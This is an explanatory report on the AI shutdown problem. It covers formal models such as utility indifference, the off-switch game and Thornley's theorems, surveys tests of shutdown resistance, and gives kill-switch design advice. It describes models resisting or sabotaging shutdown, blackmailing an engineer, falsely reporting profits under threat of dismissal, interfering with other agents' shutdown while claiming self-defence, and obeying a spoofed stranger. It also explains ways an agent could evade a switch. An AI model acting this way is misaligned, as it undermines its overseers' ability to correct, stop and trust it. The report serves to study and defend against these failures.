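The adjustment *f* is the expected value of *N* if nobody presses the button, minus the expected value of *S* if somebody does. The agent recalculates *f* for each action it considers. If it expects 100 from working and 10 from shutting down, *f* is 90, so it expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would therefore not give up any points to change the chance of a press. After a press, *f* is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by shutting down properly.

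This meets the first condition, but Soares and colleagues found that it fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing a program to repair the booking software, and making the program obey stop commands would cost one point of extra effort. (The figures are invented.)

| | Program obeys stop commands | Program ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work (*N*) | 99 | 100 |
| Shutting down (*S*) | 10 | −1,000 |
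| Adjustment (*f*) | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the program that ignores stop commands. The designer's penalty of 1,000 has no effect, because the adjustment cancels it completely. Such an agent could itself stop promptly and still leave behind a program like the one that ran at midnight on the freight company's booking server.

The method also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the adjustment gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm,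 as though planning to press the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expectation differently might fix the second fault. Instead of considering only cases in which nobody pressed the button, the agent would estimate what would have happened if nobody had pressed it. They considered the first fault harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They concluded in 2015 that the shutdown problem was unsolved, and stressed that they were studying a toy model and did not expect anyone to install such a button.

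### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a different kind of agent. It tries to achieve whatever a particular human wants, but is uncertain what that is. If somebody reaches for the switch, the agent has useful evidence that it has misjudged the situation.

The agent has three options. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. The expected values are

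acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
switching off: 0;
deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, because the human allows a good action and stops a bad one. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by deferring.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

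0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An agent that expects a higher error rate should switch itself off, which is wasteful but safe.

The danger comes when the agent is more confident. The next table changes only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
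|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

From the second row down, the alternative to deferring is to act without permission. An agent that is 99 per cent sure should bypass a human who errs one time in thirty. An agent that is 100 per cent sure gains nothing by deferring to a faultless human and loses by deferring to anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is optimal for an agent certain of its goal only if the human is perfectly rational.

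People would sometimes want an AI system to refuse to defer to a human. The researchers say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch.

An agent that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything. In the researchers' simulations, making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the human. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

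### Objections to the off-switch game

The table shows a weakness that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. As the agent learns what people want, it moves down the rows, and its reason to defer shrinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. In their model, the agent can learn about the goal only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, an agent might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

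This would do no harm if what the agent had learned were correct, but the programmers may have made a mistake in specifying how it should learn what people want. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It would resist because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

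Another concern is that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and a bell curve for the agent's beliefs. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions and showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of error, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. The theory therefore depends less on those assumptions than the first paper suggested, although the general result also includes the cases in which the agent doesn't defer.

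The game also assumes that consulting the human does not reduce the agent's payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. In the table, deferring to a faultless human at 99 per cent gains the agent only 0.2, so if interrupting an employee reduces the payoff by 0.5, the agent should act without asking.

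Garber and colleagues include Stuart Russell, who also worked on the original game, and they drop its assumption that the human knows everything the agent does. In their example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the agent has obtained code that suits only one of them. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
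|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows which row applies, and only the agent knows which column. If the agent always asks permission, the person's best policy is to agree on the new system and refuse on the old one, which averages (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs old-system code without asking, and asks only about new-system code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. So even an agent that wants exactly what the person wants and fully trusts their reasoning does better by sometimes bypassing the switch.

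In this example, the agent can solve the problem by reporting which code it has. The person can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This supports the earlier advice on what a request for approval should show. But they also prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication between the two, can make the best agent defer less often.

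### Learning from interruptions

Agents that learn by trial and error also learn from being interrupted. Perez notes that repeated interruptions could teach such an agent either to avoid them or to seek them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that interruptions don't distort.

Suppose a warehouse robot can sort parcels indoors for a reward of 6 or collect a delivery from the yard for a reward of 10. On half of its trips to the yard, staff take control and send it back with nothing because a lorry is reversing. The staff want the robot to learn its job as though these interruptions did not happen. Whether it does depends on how it calculates the value of going to the yard.

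- Sarsa, a standard learning method, uses the action that actually comes next. Half the time this is collecting the delivery, worth 10, and half the time it is the forced return, worth 0. The average is 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.
- Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best action available in the yard, whether or not the robot got to take it. That is collecting the delivery, so going to the yard remains worth 10 and the robot keeps going.

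Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible too. Safe interruptibility also requires a limit on how often people interrupt, because a robot that staff stopped on every trip would never learn what a delivery is worth.

The result is narrower than its name suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that it concerns whether interruptions interfere with learning, while their own game concerns whether the agent should allow interruptions at all. The robot learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it, so it has no reason to avoid the staff. But it also has no reason to keep their remote control working or to leave its work in a state that someone else could take over.

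### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has tried to identify which assumptions cause the trouble. In *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), he asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. As Thorstad sets them out, the theorem has six premises:

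1. The agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
3. It prefers a greater chance of a better result.
4. Shifting probability between results that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
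6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the results.

These imply that the agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

The second theorem shows how hard such a preference is to avoid. It concerns agents that discriminate finely between outcomes, as a useful agent must. Suppose the agent values shutting down now exactly as much as working until six with 50 bookings completed, and prefers 51 bookings to 50. If its preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them exactly equally, it must prefer working until six with 51 bookings to shutting down, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

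Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent earns one point a day from tomorrow for as long as it stays on, and tampering reduces the chance of a permanent shutdown by ten percentage points. If the agent values each day half as much as the day before, all its future days are worth 1 point today, and it would give up to 0.1 of a point to tamper. If it values each day at 99 per cent of the day before, they are worth 99 points, and it would give up to 9.9. An agent needs patience for any long project, so a designer can't simply remove it.

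According to Perez, Thornley leaves open whether, in practice, manipulating the shutdown button might always require the agent to give up more than it would be willing to. Putting the switch outside the VM is one way to increase what the agent would have to give up.

Thorstad answers the first theorem with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing, but its preference changes once its owner asks it to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working but prefer to stop if somebody asks. Obeying every request it hears would not be enough, however, since the dog could learn to eat where its owner can't see. Some of the replies Thorstad considers therefore reject the sixth premise, so the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button. That premise is the least natural of the six, and people who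 want an obedient agent would probably try to train it to violate this premise. They would then have to specify what counts as tampering, which is the difficulty that Soares and colleagues found with penalties.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. A person choosing between two very different careers may have no preference, and may still have none if one of them paid an extra $100 a year. If the person valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would decide the choice.

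Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If the freight company's agent stops at noon, it prefers 50 completed bookings to 40. If it stops at six, it prefers 200 to 190. But it has no preference between 50 bookings by noon and 200 by six, and it still has none if the 200 becomes 201. The argument behind the second theorem therefore no longer works.

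An agent without a preference might still tamper with the button at random, so the proposal adds another rule. The agent rejects an option if another is better for at least one possible stopping time and at least as good for all the others. Suppose blocking the button would take as much effort as five bookings. The agent would then complete 45 bookings instead of 50 if it stopped at noon, and 195 instead of 200 if it stopped at six. Blocking the button would make the agent more likely to run until six, but it gives no weight to that. It leaves the button alone because blocking it would mean fewer bookings at either stopping time.

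This solution is elegant, and it doesn't require anyone to find the exact reward that makes shutdown and work equally attractive. But it assumes that training can produce such preferences in a capable model and that they will last in new situations, which no theorem establishes. Thorstad also argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform worse. That could happen here, because an agent that has no preference about how long it runs may not prevent a crash that would end its work, even when its owner would want it to.

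### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A designer might prefer to tell the agent that disobeying a stop command is never permissible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the game in which an agent helps a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The human sends the agent preferences about the task and a shutdown instruction, which the agent can block. The paper requires the agent's preference between obeying and blocking to be independent of how much it likes the task.

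Perez reports a proof that an ordinary scale of scores can't express the rule that an agent must never block a shutdown, whatever its task is worth. Suppose blocking a shutdown carries a penalty of 1,000 points. An agent will then block it to finish a task worth 2,000. The designer can raise the penalty to a million, but some larger task could still outweigh it. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task.

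The proposed solution is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "banana" because of the first letter, and no later letter can change that. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command, and considers the task only if they tie.

Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that gives absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour might spend large resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If even the smallest reduction in the chance of disobedience outranks any amount of other work, the agent may never do that work. The priority should therefore probably apply only to a stop command that has already arrived. But an agent with that narrower rule might still prevent the command from arriving.

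Benavoli and colleagues also assume, in a passage Perez quotes, that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". For the freight company, that means somebody must still deal with the forty payments and the stranded vaccines. The proof concerns what the agent's preferences should be, not how to train a model to have them.

Nayebi (2025) also puts safety above performance, in work that Lee and colleagues class among finite-horizon provable designs. He scores safety separately from the task and proves that the higher-ranking terms still outweigh the lower ones when the system has learned them only approximately. This matters because a trained model will never match its specification exactly. The guarantee holds only if the errors are small enough and the designer has chosen the right safety terms.

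Nayebi also shows that if an attacker has altered an agent in some unknown way, no general procedure can correctly determine in every case whether the agent will remain safe indefinitely. The problem is undecidable, like the problem of determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever finish. Checking only a fixed number of future steps is feasible in some cases, and the developer could even prove the result to outsiders without revealing how the system works. Such a certificate would be valid for a limited period.

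### A system whose main goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), as Perez describes it, proposes a system whose main goal is to be switched off and whose second goal is to do useful work. A weak system can't get past the barriers that keep it running, so it does the work. A system that can get past them shuts itself down, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. This should work more reliably as the system becomes more capable, whereas most safeguards become weaker.

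In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had already argued for a similar tripwire. A system that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone.

The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that a system whose goal is to be shut down but that can't reach the button has a reason to make somebody else press it. The freight company's emergency plan would make this worse because it calls for a forced stop of any agent that leaks customer data, so an agent with Conitzer's main goal could leak some to get itself stopped. Goldstein and Robinson consider the objection less serious than it looks. They note that a shutdown-seeking system with access to its own off button would press it, but Conitzer's weak system does useful work only because it lacks that access. His design therefore needs barriers that a weak system can't defeat either by skill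 or by misbehaving until someone shuts it down.

The design also needs developers to respond properly when the system shuts itself down. Conitzer assumes that developers "will in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point". Perez says that no engineer can guarantee this. A developer with impatient customers might well treat the shutdown as a fault, strengthen the barriers and restart the system. It also matters how the system's goal defines being off, because a system with the goal of never running again might try to prevent anyone from restarting it.

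### Whose command should the agent obey?

Nearly all these models have one button and one person who may press it. But a working agent receives messages from many people, some of whom have no right to stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. This agent would have done well in a test of whether it resists shutdown, as would the legitimate agents that obeyed the web-page texts of Lee and colleagues.

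The off-switch game gives the agent a reason to be more selective about whose stop commands it obeys. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that an action is good, and a stranger who knows nothing about the matter approves or stops it at random. Deferring to the stranger is worth 9 − 11 × 0.5 = 3.5, while acting is worth 7, so the agent should ignore the stranger. An agent that gives every stop command absolute priority would obey the stranger, so a competitor could halt the freight company's bookings with an email.

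But an agent that checks for itself whether commands are genuine can wrongly reject one from its owner. A program outside the model should therefore verify who sent the order and then stop the VM, regardless of how the model would have responded.

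## What have AI models done when faced with shutdown?

Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how often language models resist shutdown, and their results range from zero to over 90 per cent. Much of the spread arises because the tests put models under very different pressures and count different things as resistance.

### A warning in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would switch them off. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, according to Thorstad's description of the paper.

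Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, ran a similar test on a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model interfered with the shutdown in 39 per cent of runs when the researchers only warned it of the shutdown, and in 2.56 per cent when they told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun found this version better than earlier DeepSeek models at obeying such explicit orders. It used DeepSeek's public interface and says it received no money or special access from the company.

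The user asked the models for answers and a notice warned that a shutdown would interrupt the work, but nobody ordered the models to allow it or said which mattered more. Thorstad reports that a team at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Telling the models why they were being shut down also eliminated it, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

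Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the resistance, but perhaps not all of it. The psychologist Peter Marshall, whose essay appears in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, notes that a much larger experiment found some resistance even after researchers had told the models that shutdown took priority, and he calls the reason an open question. Thorstad replies that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4, and that the task was harmless, so the results show little about what a model would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

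### An order to stop during ordinary work

The best evidence on recent models comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). They took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and recorded the model's response. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 requests. Fifty of the tasks came from real developers' conversations, and the rest from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.

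The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first have a separate program check whether the shutdown request carried a trusted person's digital signature. Biyani and colleagues call this person the "operator", although the role is closer to the owner's. They counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

Models failed to comply with about 2 per cent of the requests overall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed to comply with at most 0.3 per cent of requests in any of the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly released model, did worst. In the developers' conversations, it failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of the plainest requests, which asked it to stop now.

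The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, where non-compliance was highest, and for two further experiments without signatures. One of these used genuine requests, and the other used 32 false requests per model, which the researchers planted in files and data the agent read.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
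| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An unsigned message could come from anyone, so Fable 5's 23 per cent is less alarming than it looks. The same caution led the model to ignore 31 of the 32 false requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request and most of the false ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had fairly low rates of both ignoring genuine requests and obeying false ones. The experiment with unsigned genuine requests was much smaller, with 300 responses per model on each benchmark, so its figures are less precise.

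Models sometimes confirmed that a signed shutdown request was genuine and still did not stop. The published percentages imply that this happened in roughly 300 cases, or about one request in 200. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another case, it was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly spent, and it treated the order as a reason to hurry.

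In most of the non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without stating a refusal or asking for a delay. A company that monitors its agents only for explicit refusals would miss these cases.

The test has important gaps. It measures how a model responds to a request to stop, not whether it would try to prevent such a request, so an agent that talked its owner out of asking would get a perfect score. A response agreeing to stop also doesn't prove that the program has ended. All the tasks involved software, and models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how much each transcript looked like a test. The developers' conversations scored about the same as real use, while the benchmark tasks were easy to recognise as tests.

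GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was not among the seven models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in none of the cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent. This was not a shutdown test, but GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues asked it to, which suggests that a model can stop when asked and still often do things that make somebody want to stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

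### Tests that put pressure on the model

In the best-known test, from May 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an office assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and came across compromising emails about the engineer responsible. The model resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*. Quartz adds that Anthropic could get every version it tested to misbehave to preserve itself.

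Anthropic designed that scenario to corner the model, so the 84 per cent is not an estimate of how often blackmail would happen in an office. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) also relied on a small number of handwritten scenarios. Chen, Su and colleagues set out to overcome this limitation in *The Shadow Self* (2026). The smaller version of their benchmark, IMPRESS, has 1,396 scenarios. Nobody asks the agent for anything harmful, and it always has a safe way to do its job, but something in the background might tempt it to do harm.

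Across 21 models, agents took the harmful action a scenario was built around, such as deceiving somebody or leaking private data, in 20.9 per cent of scenarios on average. The rate was 15.8 per cent where the temptation was a threat of shutdown or a restriction on the agent. That figure covers all the harmful actions tested, so it is not the share of agents that resisted shutdown. The rate was higher, at 26 per cent, where the temptation was to save effort. In scenarios that tested for blackmail, it was 0.3 per cent.

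Another language model, GPT-4o, did the scoring, and the researchers told it which harmful action to look for. They had people check its judgments, but the rates still depend on what GPT-4o counted as that action.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives models a direct choice in each of the 1,000 cases in its SurvivalBench. The agent can either behave ethically and risk being shut down, or protect itself by doing harm. For example, an agent that allocates medical resources learns of a more efficient rival and can secretly alter the rival's test results.

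Lu and colleagues asked 20 models for two answers each, one to show to users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, though it refused to answer in about a third of the cases.

Asking for a public answer and a concealed one strongly suggests that the two should differ, and a model that follows instructions well may simply supply the contrast. GPT-5-Chat's answers therefore do not show that it secretly wanted to survive. When Lu and colleagues asked for a single answer instead, Llama 3.1 8B chose the harmful option in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with 45.9 per cent of its inner thoughts. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks.

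In their other experiment, which is closer to a real job, four models managed a company's accounts under a warning that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the profitable years correctly. By the third year of losses, three reported a false profit in four out of five runs, and the fourth did so in two out of five. Five runs per model is very few, and comparing profitable years with loss-making ones can't show whether the threat of dismissal or the losses themselves prompted the false reports.

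### One agent ordered to stop another

A company might use one agent to supervise others and switch them off when they misbehave. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in situations like this. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs and 8.4 per cent of control runs.

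*ИИ иска право на самозащита*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the attempts became more common as the number of agents grew and as the shutdown looked more final. Some agents claimed a right to self-defence as justification. The experiments took place in controlled environments, so they don't show how often this would happen in a company's own systems. But 38.3 per cent is far too high for anyone to rely on a second agent to carry out a shutdown.

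### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | What the model faced | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fangcun | A warning that shutdown was coming | Interfering with the shutdown | 39% |
| Fangcun | An instruction to allow the shutdown | Interfering with the shutdown | 2.56% |
| ShutdownMod | A request to stop, with a signature to check | Postponing, refusing or carrying on | 0% to 11.7%, depending on model and tasks |
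| Claude Opus 4 | Replacement, and compromising emails | Blackmail | 84% |
| IMPRESS | A threat or restriction in the background | A harmful action | 15.8% |
| SurvivalBench | A choice between shutdown and doing harm | A harmful choice in the hidden answer | 0% to 92.7%, depending on model |
| Knecht and colleagues | Another agent's shutdown | Interfering with the shutdown | 38.3% |

The two Fangcun rows are the clearest comparison because they use the same model and task. Replacing a warning with an instruction cut the rate by more than 90%. Other rows are harder to compare. For example, ShutdownMod counts a polite request for five more minutes as a failure, while the Opus 4 test counts only blackmail. The blackmail rate is still much higher because the scenario was far more extreme.

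Test results also depend on whether the model acts or only chooses an option. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to pick an option in a described situation, it picked the harmful one 13.5 per cent of the time. When it worked as an agent with tools in the same kinds of situation, it took the harmful action 20 per cent of the time. A questionnaire can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and asking for its hidden thoughts can have the opposite effect.

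The models differ too, and newer ones have since replaced most of those in IMPRESS and SurvivalBench. But newer models don't necessarily behave better, as the gap between Fable 5 and Qwen 3.8 shows.

### What might cause the resistance

Most of the evidence is consistent with models trying to finish their tasks. Biyani and colleagues classified the reasons models gave for not stopping. In the developers' conversations, the most common reason was that the task came first, at 25.8 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2, it was suspicion of the request, at 38.6 per cent, mostly from Qwen. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and even a stated reason does not prove what caused a model's behaviour.

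Self-preservation has less support as an explanation. The models that DeepMind tested stopped resisting when told that they were about to be wiped and replaced, whereas models that valued their own survival should have resisted more. Marshall adds that a rabbit running from a fox and an AI system avoiding shutdown are only superficially alike, because the rabbit's body has to rebuild itself constantly to stay alive and software has no equivalent need.

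Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation in three small open models. The models made harmful choices more often when the researchers strengthened this pattern and less often when they weakened it. The finding could help developers detect or reduce such behaviour, but the researchers don't claim that it proves the models have a personality.

Adding a paragraph about the importance of the mission raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. Because the paragraph also included a statement that shutdown would turn the model into a "useless entity", the increase could be evidence of either task completion or self-preservation. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model that is off can't finish its task.

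### Stopping an agent on somebody else's machine

Website owners can't reach a visiting agent's VM, so the relevant test for them is KILLBENCH. As the first section described, its best stopping text halted about half of harmful runs but also disrupted most legitimate agents.

Lee and colleagues also tested a model with its safety training removed. It never refused a harmful task on its own, but the best text still halted it in 39 per cent of runs and the handwritten command in 36 per cent. The legal warning halted it in only 0.16 per cent. Citing the law apparently works only on models trained to follow it, so the warning is least useful against agents without that training, which website owners have most reason to fear.

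Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on pages where misuse would do serious damage, such as payment or bulk download pages. This would spare legitimate agents elsewhere on the site, but it would not help against an agent that reaches the data without opening those pages.

A larger problem is that the text a website uses to stop AI agents looks to a model much like the false requests in *ShutdownMod*. The freight company wants its agent to ignore an unsigned order that a stranger has planted in a file. If developers train models to do that, the models will probably ignore stopping text on websites too. Lee and colleagues regard such text as a stopgap and would prefer an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do on a website.

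Until such a channel exists, website owners should rely mainly on controls over their own systems, as Hugging Face did in July. They don't need the agent's cooperation to block an account, revoke a password or limit how much anyone can download.

### Which results matter for a switch outside the guest

*ShutdownMod* and KILLBENCH measure whether a model obeys an instruction. Their results matter when a company asks an agent to wind down its work, but they can't be used to judge how reliable a forced stop is.

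In Fangcun's test, the model could reach the shutdown mechanism from inside its own environment. The result is a good reason to put the switch outside the guest, but it does not show that a model can defeat a switch placed outside. The 39 per cent figure is also a reason not to warn the agent before a forced stop.

Blackmail and false reports are a different danger because they influence the people who decide whether to use the switch. Moving the switch to the host doesn't stop an agent from persuading an employee not to press it. The freight company should therefore base the decision on records from the host, the bank and the booking system, not on the agent's own reports. The employee who decides should also be able to tell a colleague about a threat without using any system the agent can read.

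Knecht and colleagues' results concern what carries out the shutdown order. If the freight company used a second AI agent to stop the first, the switch would again depend on a model's willingness to comply, even though the switch was outside the first agent's VM. An ordinary program should stop the agent, and no AI agent should be able to cancel or delay the shutdown.

A clear, signed order is still worth sending first if the agent is not doing urgent harm, because the best models nearly always obey. But if the company had 1,000 agents and each ignored the order 0.3 per cent of the time, about three would keep working. The host should therefore force the stop after a short, fixed delay, regardless of the agent's reply.

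## Who should hold the switch, and how is access to it protected?

A forced stop works regardless of how the agent replies, but someone must have the right to order it. Rules about who has that right can fail because nobody who holds it acts in time, or because somebody stops the system by mistake or out of malice. On the escalator near Boston, every passenger was allowed to press the button, but none did. Perez points out that such an open rule also lets anyone press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt may injure riders.

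In March 2026, intruders got into the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, they reportedly used a feature that lets administrators wipe company devices remotely. They caused a worldwide disruption without needing any destructive software of their own. The devices were not AI systems, but a kill switch also puts an organisation's machines out of use, and an intruder who gains access to it can use it against the organisation in the same way.

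### One holder or two?

Suppose the freight company gives five employees the right to stop its agent. In an emergency, each is reachable in time with probability 0.8. Each also has a 0.01 chance a year of causing a wrongful stop, whether through error, malice or a stolen password. (The figures are invented.)

If any one of them may act, the stop fails only when all five are out of reach:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 per cent.

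The chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent.

If two must agree, the stop also fails when the company can reach only one of them:

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00672, or about 0.67 per cent.

A wrongful stop now takes at least two people going wrong in the same year:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.00098, or about 0.1 per cent.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that the stop fails in an emergency | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
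|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.001% |

If all five had to agree, the stop would fail in two emergencies out of three.

The 0.1 per cent figure is too high for honest mistakes, because two people who each make one mistake a year will rarely make it about the same stop on the same day. It is more realistic for stolen passwords, because a thief who has one password can keep it until he gets the second.

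Requiring a second approval raises the chance of a missed stop by 0.64 percentage points in each emergency and lowers the yearly chance of a wrongful stop by about 4.8 points. With one emergency a year, the company should let a single employee act if a missed stop would cost more than about 7.5 times as much as a wrongful one. With one emergency every ten years, the threshold rises to about 75 times. One person should be enough at the freight company, because a wrongful stop would delay some bookings, while a missed one could let its customer database leak.

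The company can test how reachable its employees are. AWS sells a service called multi-party approval, in which a team has to authorise certain commands, and administrators can now send the team a test request. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing this every 90 days, because people leave, lose interest or were the wrong choice. The result can change how many approvals the company decides to require. If each employee were reachable only half the time, a rule requiring one approval would fail in 3 per cent of emergencies, and a rule requiring two would fail in 19 per cent.

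### When the holders fail together

These calculations assume that the five employees are independent, so one person's absence or mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. But they probably all sign in through the same service. If that service is down in one emergency out of a hundred, the chance of failure under the single-approval rule rises from 0.03 to about 1.03 per cent. Adding more employees would hardly reduce it, because none of them could sign in during an outage.

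AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* lists ways a company can lose its usual sign-in system, including a compromised identity provider (the service that confirms who somebody is), a configuration mistake and an attack that floods the system with traffic. An agent loose in the company's network might cause any of these, so sign-in is more likely to fail during an emergency than on an ordinary day.

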